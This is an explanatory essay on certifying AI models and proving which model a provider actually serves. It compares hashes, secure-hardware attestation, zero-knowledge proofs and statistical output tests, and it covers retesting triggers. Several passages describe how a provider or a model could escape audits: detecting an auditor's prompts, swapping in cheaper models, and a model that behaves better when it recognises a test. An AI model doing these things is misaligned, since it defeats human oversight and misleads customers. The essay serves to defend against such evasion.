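The two kinds of score are easy to confuse. According to TNW, a widely repeated comparison put Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison was 62.7% to 7.8%. The problem had already appeared in July, when OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described how retaining Sol's reasoning and condensing its sessions affected its results. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra support its point.

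ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure dangerous capabilities, and the harness may matter less in other tests. But condensing the record also helped GPT-5.5 with long hacking tasks. In a third set-up, ARC Prize let Astra run code, and Astra wrote its own planners and maze solvers. ARC Prize describes those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, which is a sensible way to read any agent's score.

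### What a certificate should name

A certificate that named only "GPT-6 Astra" would therefore leave out most of what determined the result. Signatories to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) already accept that a risk assessment should consider the software around a model and the computing resources available when it runs, as far as they can foresee them. The code also requires elicitation that matches both the abilities of likely misusers and the model's expected use, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

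A useful certificate would name at least:

1. the exact version of the weights, and the numerical precision at which the servers run them
2. the system prompt and safeguards
3. the harness, tools and network access
4. the largest computing budget and number of attempts that the assessor tested
5. whether the assessor fine-tuned the model, and whether users can
6. who may use it, such as the developer's staff, selected customers or the public
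7. the claim under test, the result and its margin of error
8. the assessor, the date, and the changes that would end the certificate's validity.

For example, Ames might certify that version 4.2 of Larch's model broke into fewer than 20% of a set of practice networks when tested with its filters on, no internet access and at most 10 million tokens per task. The bank could then tell that the certificate didn't cover a version connected to the bank's email system.

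The obvious objection to a certificate this precise is that it would cover almost nobody. Six effort levels, four harnesses, five system prompts and filters that can be on or off make 240 combinations, which is more than Ames can test. Ames could instead test the strongest set-up that Larch allows and certify everything weaker. That would be much more practical, but Ames would need to know which set-ups are weaker. On the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort, so Ames should also test a few set-ups below the limit in case one does unexpectedly well.

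### Which changes should require a new test

Larch might change its system prompt every week. If each change required a three-week test, a year of changes would take 156 weeks to test. But if changes never required a new test, Larch could have a weak version certified and then sell a much stronger one.

American laws and proposals are mostly vague about how much a model can change before it needs a new report or review. California's SB 53 requires a new public report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model. A large developer must explain in its framework how it decides what counts as substantial, so two companies could make the same update and only one would have to report it. Gottheimer's bill would require a new government review on similar grounds.

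Some early safety frameworks set numerical triggers for testing. In 2024 Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's policy that year set the threshold at a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated improvements. Anthropic now asks whether a new model is "significantly more capable". That is harder for an outsider to check than a number, but a numerical trigger can miss a change that uses little training, such as a better harness.

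The European code combines short evaluations with full assessments. Developers run the short evaluations, which can be automated, at trigger points they choose and justify in their frameworks. The European Commission lists possible triggers based on time, training computing, user access, the computing power used when the model runs, and roughly what tools and permissions the model has. Developers do a full assessment before release, and again if they have reason to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds. The code's examples include further training, new tools and more computing power when the model runs. Developers don't have to repeat any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate.

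This seems to be the best existing approach because it covers changes that don't alter the weights. Its main weakness is that the developer chooses the trigger points, though the AI Office can see and question them.

European law also treats a developer's own changes differently from other people's. The European Commission regards everything Larch does to a model after its main training run starts as part of the same model's life, and expects Larch to keep assessing the risks throughout. According to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two texts by the law firm Orrick, an earlier draft would have let a developer's modifications create a new model. The final rule makes it harder for Larch to avoid its duties by renaming a product. But two versions can now be the same model in law and still pose different risks, so a customer can't take legal identity as evidence of safety.

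An outside company that modifies Larch's model takes on the duties of a provider only if the change is significant. The European Commission's indicative threshold is a third of the computing power used in the original training. If Larch used 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be 2 × 10²⁵. A fine-tuning run that removed the model's refusals might need only 10²¹, 20,000 times less. The Commission accepts that few modifications may currently reach the threshold. Because the threshold is only indicative, a modification well below it that greatly increased the danger might still count, but a small company would have little reason to expect that.

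A shared standard could match the size of the test to the type of change:

| Change | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| Long further training run | Full test |
| Small fine-tuning run | Short tests of capability and refusals, then a full test if the results move much |
| New harness, tools or internet access | Repeat the agent tests with them |
| Computing budget above the tested limit | Repeat the hardest tasks at the new budget |
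| New system prompt or filter | Repeat the safeguard tests |
| Release to a wider group of users | Check that the safeguards suit the new users |
| Someone else publishes a better harness or attack | Repeat the tests it could affect |

The last case has no close equivalent in tracing metals. Larch has changed nothing, but its model can now do more than it could when Ames tested it.

Developers should compare each new version with the last one that had a full test. Suppose a rule requires a full test whenever the score on a short test rises by more than five points from one version to the next. Larch makes eight updates, each adding four points, and the score climbs from 30% to 62% without triggering the rule. If the rule measured the rise from the last full test, the second update would trigger it, because the score would be eight points higher. Short tests can also miss a gradual rise by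 chance, so the standard should also require a full test after a fixed time, perhaps six months.

### After the weights are published

Once Larch publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, remove the safeguards, fine-tune the model and connect it to any tools. Larch no longer controls the system prompt, harness, budget or users that a certificate would name.

An assessor should therefore test a model intended for publication under the worst reasonably foreseeable conditions. Ames would remove the safeguards, since a good result with the filters on would be nearly irrelevant. It would then fine-tune the model as a misuser might, and give it a strong harness and a large budget.

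The certificate would also need to allow for better tools in future. Suppose Larch's model breaks into 30% of practice networks in the strongest set-up available today, and the danger threshold is 50%. Next year a new harness adds 25 points, which puts the model above the threshold. Larch could respond with stronger safeguards if the model were still on its own servers, but it couldn't recall the weights if it had published them. A standard might therefore set a lower limit for open-weight models, say 25%.

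This holds developers of open-weight models to a stricter limit than developers of closed models with the same abilities. The difference seems justified for severe risks, though open-weight developers could fairly complain about it.

Publishing a model's weights also makes verification easier. Any assessor can test the model without the developer's permission and repeat the test years later. A user can check that a downloaded file is identical to the certified one. An unmodified open-weight model may therefore be the easiest kind to certify accurately, even though a certificate can do little to control how people use it.

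The certificate would stop applying as soon as someone altered the file. The EU's exemptions for open-source models don't cover those with systemic risk, so Larch would keep its duties. But a person who fine-tuned the model with little compute would probably not become a provider, and so might have no duty to test the altered version. Larch's assessment should therefore cover the modifications it can foresee, starting with the removal of refusals. Websites that host models could help by displaying a certificate only beside the exact file it covers.

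### What carries over from goods

Some lessons from tracing goods apply quite well to models, especially to what goes into them. Only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, so assessors know where to look, as they do with smelters. These runs also need large numbers of specialised chips, which are physical, expensive and countable.

The refinery's arithmetic therefore works better for computing power than for models. Suppose Larch has 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and they run at 40% of that speed on average. In 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, they perform

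100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations.

If Larch reports 6 × 10²⁵ operations for training and 2 × 10²⁵ for serving customers, about 2.4 × 10²⁵ are missing from its account. That is more than twice the EU's threshold for a model with systemic risk, so an auditor would have good reason to ask about an undeclared training run.

This is weaker evidence than surplus metal. The gap would disappear if the chips had really run at about 31% of their top speed, so the auditor would need detailed usage records. A gap also wouldn't show what Larch had trained, and Larch could have rented other chips elsewhere. Still, developers already have to produce some of the figures. The European Commission expects them to estimate a large run's computing power before it starts, and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the run will pass the threshold.

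Developers can trace training data too. Larch could record where each dataset came from and what it removed, much as a trader keeps certified tin apart. These records would help an assessor check a claim that Larch had left out certain papers on pathogens, or the questions from a shared safety test. They wouldn't prove that the model hadn't learned the same information from other sources, and the check would depend on Larch recording everything it used.

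Labour audits are the closest precedent because they assess how a company behaves. ISO calls the absence of child labour a "production characteristic" and notes that it normally leaves no mark on the product, so an auditor has to visit the factory, read its records and talk to workers in private. Similarly, examining Larch's model wouldn't show whether a manager had ignored a failed test or whether too many employees could copy the weights.

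A finding about conduct can also remain useful for longer than a test score. Larch might release 20 versions in a year under the same procedure. An assessor could audit that procedure once a year, including how Larch decides which changes need a new test. Other assessors could issue narrower certificates for particular versions and set-ups. If the first assessor found the procedure reliable, Larch could reasonably run more of the short tests itself. But the bank would still need evidence that the model on Larch's servers was the version named in the certificate.

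## How to prove that the tested model is the one in use

In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted its diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test from clues such as speed, air pressure and steering wheel position. The software ran the pollution controls at full strength during a test and relaxed them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen had sold about 11 million cars with the software.

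Larch could mislead its assessors as Volkswagen did, by releasing a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. It could also give Ames one model and the bank another, for example by sending every question from Ames's account to a more cautious version. Proof of identity can expose such a swap, but it wouldn't have exposed Volkswagen, because its cars ran identical software in the laboratory and on the road.

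Swaps can also happen without any intent to deceive, such as when an engineer compresses a model to cut costs or loads the wrong version by mistake. The bank needs to know either way, and it has four main ways to find out.

### A hash of the weights

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Ames hashes the file of weights with a public function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters, and records the result in the certificate. Later, somebody hashes the file on Larch's servers with the same function and compares the two hashes. A server that reads two billion bytes a second can hash a trillion-byte model in under ten minutes.

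SHA-256 mixes each 64-byte block of the file into a running 256-bit result by shifting, adding and combining bits over 64 rounds, then carries that result into the next block. If Larch changes a single number in the file from 0.12 to 0.13, the running result differs from that block onwards, and later steps spread the difference until about half of the final bits are different. Two different files have a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of producing the same hash by accident, and nobody knows a practical way to make them do so on purpose.

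A hash identifies only the file it was computed from. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can hash it themselves, but the bank never receives Larch's file. Larch could therefore hash the certified version, report a match and serve a different version.

A hash of the weights also doesn't cover prompts or tools. Ames could hash the files containing the system prompt, filter settings and harness code too, but a new hash shows only that a file changed, not how much. Saving the same weights in a different file format produces an unrelated hash, just as replacing the model does.

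### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area with encrypted memory that is meant to keep out even the machine's owner. The chip hashes the software it has loaded there and signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the manufacturer's public key. This signed statement, called an attestation, lets the bank learn what is running on Larch's servers without visiting them.

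Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, proposed using such hardware both for the safety test and for later use of the model. With Ames and Larch, it would work like this:

1. Ames and Larch check that the environment is running software they have both approved.
2. Larch sends in its weights and Ames sends in its tasks and scoring code, all encrypted, so neither sees the other's secrets.
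3. The environment runs the test and publishes the score in a public log, with a signature that ties it to hashes of the model, the tasks and the code.
4. When Larch later serves the bank, a new environment loads the model and stops if its hash doesn't match the log.
5. The bank receives a signed statement with each reply, which links the reply to the prompt, the model and the test score.

This would also let an assessor reuse secret tasks without exposing them to each developer.

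Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's secure hardware and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU). It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much, mainly because it ran on a general-purpose processor, which cost $2.61 per 100,000 tokens even without the secure environment. They expect that secure GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times, but noted that the technology did not yet support spreading a model over several GPUs, as the largest models require.

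The bank also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack these environments. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) adds that this approach ties a service to particular GPUs and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Larch could run the same audit on several manufacturers' hardware, so each customer could rely on the manufacturer they trusted, but then a flaw in any one manufacturer's hardware could leak the weights or the tasks.

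Under the proposal, if a model is too big for the secure hardware, Larch may have a compressed copy tested and serve the original, with an attestation that the copy was made from it. The attestation doesn't prove that the two behave alike. In the prototype, the compressed model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge and the uncompressed one 58.9%, though the two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in. If compression reduced hacking ability by a similar amount, the copy could score below a danger threshold that the original would exceed.

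### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that particular weights produced a particular reply without revealing the weights or requiring the bank to trust a chip manufacturer. Larch first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that ties it to one set of weights but keeps them hidden. It then attaches a proof to a reply, and the bank checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the reply.

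Checking can be much cheaper than repeating the work. A language model spends most of its time multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices. Suppose Larch claims that *A* × *B* = *C*, where each matrix has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns. Repeating the calculation the ordinary way takes 125 billion multiplications. The bank can instead pick a column *r* of 5,000 random numbers and check whether

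*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*,

which takes only 75 million. If *C* is correct, the two sides always agree. If any entry is wrong, they agree only if the random numbers happen to cancel the error. When all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime number near two billion, the chance of that is at most about one in two billion.

A real proof is more complicated because the bank can't see *A*, and because Larch must link the checks for every layer of the model. Larch also generates the random numbers by hashing its own earlier messages, so the bank doesn't have to be present and Larch can't choose convenient numbers.

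The cost of proofs has fallen quickly. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion parameters. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that it tested on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports the costs. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes another new system.

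| System | Model size | Time to prove | Compared with running the model | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 34 seconds for 1,024 tokens | 341 times as long | Yes |
| FlashProve | 400 billion, 17 billion active | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, averaged over a batch | 72–94 times the GPU time | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 41–50 times as long | No |

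These figures are only roughly comparable because the researchers used different hardware and baselines. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 388 seconds for zkLLM on a model of the same size. But the improvement is too large to come only from differences in measurement. According to Anthropic's report, as relayed by Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens of the model that FlashProve used.

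The bank would need about 17 seconds to check a FlashProve proof on an ordinary 24-thread processor. Larch would need 39 minutes to prepare its commitment, which would cover about 16 million requests. Sable's proofs take less computation relative to running the model, but each one reveals a little about the weights. Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so Sable suits open-weight models for now.

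Larch could reduce the computation needed by proving only one reply in 1,000, selected at random after it can no longer change any of them. Based on FlashProve's figures, the proofs would then add roughly 7–9% to its GPU time. If Larch had used a cheaper model for 1% of ten million replies, about 100 of those 100,000 replies would be selected, so it would almost certainly be caught.

Length is a harder problem. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, while the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests allowed at least 10 million. Even without that limit, FlashProve would take about 25 hours to prove 10 million tokens on one GPU, assuming its speed stayed the same.

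The proof also applies to a slightly different model from the one most companies serve. Ordinary services use floating-point numbers, and the rounding depends on the hardware and on how many requests are processed together. FlashProve and Sable need exact arithmetic, so their proofs cover a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that researchers compared 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference with the whole-number model's preferred tokens, and none matched at every position.

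Solberg's figures make that result less surprising. On one set of texts, FlashProve's preferred token differed from the ordinary model's at 6.8% of positions. If those differences were independent, a reply of 100 tokens would match throughout with probability 0.932¹⁰⁰, or less than one in 1,000. Even an honest company therefore can't serve the ordinary model and prove the whole-number version. Larch would have to serve the whole-number version, and Ames would have to test it. The loss of quality may be small, since Sable's versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on a general-knowledge test.

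Song tries to avoid this problem by leaving the normal service unchanged and checking random pieces of its computation, with an allowance for rounding. If half the pieces are wrong, 20 random checks will miss them with probability 0.5²⁰, about one in a million. But a dishonest developer could generate proof after proof until the random checks missed the wrong pieces. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts and wants the chance that any of them succeeds to be below 2⁻⁴⁰. This takes 105 checks, since 2⁶⁴ × 0.5¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹. The system makes 105 checks in each of three groups.

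Random checks are much worse at catching small changes. If only 1% of the pieces are wrong, 20 checks miss them all 82% of the time. Under Song's default settings, a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong in every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the computation would require 2,073 checks instead of 315, and each proof would take about 6.6 times as much work. Song argues that the common ways of saving money, such as switching to a smaller model, change far more than half of the computation. That is plausible, but *FlashProve-Next* is a preprint by one independent researcher. Its method is also slow, taking 450 seconds of GPU time to produce a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

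### Comparing outputs

Unlike hashes, attestations and proofs, which all need Larch's cooperation, a statistical test needs only the replies that any customer receives. In *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), the auditor collects replies to the same prompts from a trusted reference copy and from the service. If both use the same model with the same settings, two replies from different sources should be about as similar as two replies from one source.

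Gao and colleagues measure this with a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = E[*k*(*p*, *p*′)] + E[*k*(*q*, *q*′)] − 2E[*k*(*p*, *q*)]

Here *p* and *p*′ are two replies from the reference, *q* and *q*′ are two from the service, and E means the average over all such pairs for the same prompt. The function *k* measures how similar two replies are, and the version that worked best counts the positions at which they have the same token. Suppose that, on average, two reference replies agree at 30% of positions, two service replies agree at 34%, and a reference reply and a service reply agree at 27%. The MMD is then 0.30 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.27 = 0.10. If the two sources were identical, the MMD would be close to zero.

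To find out whether an MMD of 0.10 could be due to chance, the auditor can pool all the replies, then repeatedly split them at random into two groups and recalculate the MMD. If fewer than 5% of these random splits give a value as high as the original, the auditor concludes that the sources differ.

With 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, the test detected compression and watermarking (hidden patterns that mark text as machine-written) in a median of 77.4% of trials. A harder version of the test, for services that return text instead of tokens, detected every replacement of one model by another except those within the Llama family, which it detected about three-quarters of the time. It could usually detect fine-tuning after only 42 training steps.

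Gao and colleagues then tested commercial services in the summer of 2024. They covered 31 combinations of company and model, from nine companies and four Llama models, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Some differed more from the real model than a completely different model would have. Perplexity's services failed every test, while those of Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed every one. The paper discloses that co-author Liang co-founded Together AI. Each audit cost less than $1, and the code is public, so anyone can repeat the test.

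A service may fail the test because of compression, a watermark or a mistake in the settings, so a failure doesn't prove cheating. A service can also differ from the reference without being worse. On a set of programming problems, the size of the statistical difference explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between accuracy scores.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the same method on unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, and flagged one reseller's versions of GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini. It warns that passing the test does not certify that a service runs the model it claims to, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample.

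### How small a change escapes

Mild compression is often hard to detect. Models commonly store each number in 16 bits, and a company can save memory by using 8 or 4 instead. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compared three statistical tests, and none reliably detected 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral models. Gao and colleagues' test was also much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones, though that difference probably matters less to a customer.

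Whether a test detects a substituted model can depend on the prompt. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) looked for signs that a service had replaced a small 16-bit model with a 4-bit one. It detected the 4-bit model in 42% of replies to a prompt that allowed many different answers, but in only 6% of replies to a prompt with more predictable answers, barely above the false-alarm rate of about 5%.

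A provider can also swap the model for only some of its traffic. If it replaces a fraction *ε* of replies, and each replaced reply gives itself away with probability *q*, the auditor needs about

*m* = ln(1/*δ*) / (*εq*)

queries to have a 1 − *δ* chance of seeing at least one telltale reply. With *q* = 0.42, a tenth of replies replaced and a 5% chance of missing them all, this gives 72 queries. If the provider replaces only one reply in 100, it gives about 713. The true number may be higher, because if honest replies set off the alarm 5% of the time, a single telltale reply proves very little.

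Benchmark scores are a poor substitute for these tests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) notes that randomly switching between the original model and a substitute brings a service's score closer to the original's. Suppose the original answers 70% of questions correctly and a compressed version answers 66%. A service that uses each half the time would score about 68%, and that two-point drop is within the margin of error for a 500-question test, which is about four points either way.

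Larch could also detect the test, as Volkswagen did, by recognising the auditor's standard prompts. It could then answer those with the certified model and everything else with a cheaper one. The auditor should therefore write new prompts that resemble the bank's usual questions and send them through the bank's account.

### A compressed model with a new prompt

Suppose that in March Ames tested version 4.2 of Larch's model with 16-bit weights, and recorded the precision and the system prompt in the certificate. In June Larch starts serving the bank a 4-bit version and adds a system prompt instruction to answer financial questions without warnings. Larch still calls the new combination "version 4.2".

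| Method | Would it detect the compression? | Would it detect the new prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | Yes, if an outsider hashes the file the servers load | No, unless Ames also recorded a hash of the prompt |
| Attestation | Yes | Only if the hardware also hashes the prompt |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes, because Larch could not produce a valid proof | Yes, if the bank knows the full prompt or Larch committed to it |
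| Statistical test | Probably | Probably, if the prompt changes typical answers |

The bank doesn't have Larch's weights, so it needs another reference for the statistical test. Ames could supply one by saving a few hundred replies in March. Gao and colleagues suggest this approach for checking whether a service has changed over time. The uniformity test detected hidden system prompts written to break a model's safeguards, but an instruction that affects only financial questions would be easy to miss if the test prompts were about other topics.

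If the alarm goes off, the bank still won't know which change caused it. It could ask Larch to restore the March prompt for an hour and run the test again. If the difference remains, the weights or the settings have probably changed.

The bank would then need to find out whether the change makes the model less safe, which none of the four methods can show. In Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, the 4-bit model did noticeably worse than the uncompressed model on general knowledge, but it gave toxic answers to about as many prompts (12 of 500, compared with 13). On that evidence, the bank might worry more about the prompt than the compression and ask Ames to repeat the safeguard tests first.

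Larch could have avoided the dispute by disclosing the compression. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the secure hardware can compress the model and sign a statement that the 4-bit version came from the certified weights. Ames could then run a short set of tests on the new version instead of repeating the full evaluation.

### Prototypes and working methods in 2026

Hashing is already routine for open-weight models, because websites that host them commonly publish a hash for each file. Statistical testing is also ready to use, and it is the only one of the four methods that a customer can apply to a closed model without permission.

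Attestation is in commercial use, though mostly to protect privacy. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, for example, lets outsiders inspect the software that handles users' requests. *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* announced Anthropic's research on related tools to protect its model weights and users' data, but doesn't show that Anthropic's commercial models run this way.

Zero-knowledge proofs for large models are still laboratory demonstrations. According to Mint's *What is FlashProve?*, Anthropic has not announced plans to use the system in its own products. Ticong reports that FlashProve's public code is labeled an unmaintained research artifact. Anthropic's researchers verified the protocol using Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, but Help Net Security notes that they don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all match.

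For now, an assessor who tests a closed frontier model mostly has to rely on the developer's claim that customers get the same model, which limits how much assurance any audit can give. AAL-4, the highest of the AI Assurance Levels, would need something like attestation or proofs.

### The right model can still be unsafe

Even a perfect proof for every reply would show only that Larch serves the model Ames tested. If Ames's tests were poor, the proofs would still hold, and the bank would be using a badly tested model. If the model recognises tests and behaves better in them, its weights, hash and proofs would be the same in the test and at the bank. Customers' proofs also wouldn't reveal a stronger model that Larch used only internally.

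Researchers at West Virginia University first exposed Volkswagen's high emissions by driving its cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. The bank could do something similar by letting Ames examine a random sample of its real conversations, with customers' details removed. Proof of which model produced the conversations would make the sample more useful, because the developer's other customers with the same hash and system prompt would know that any fault Ames found might affect them too.
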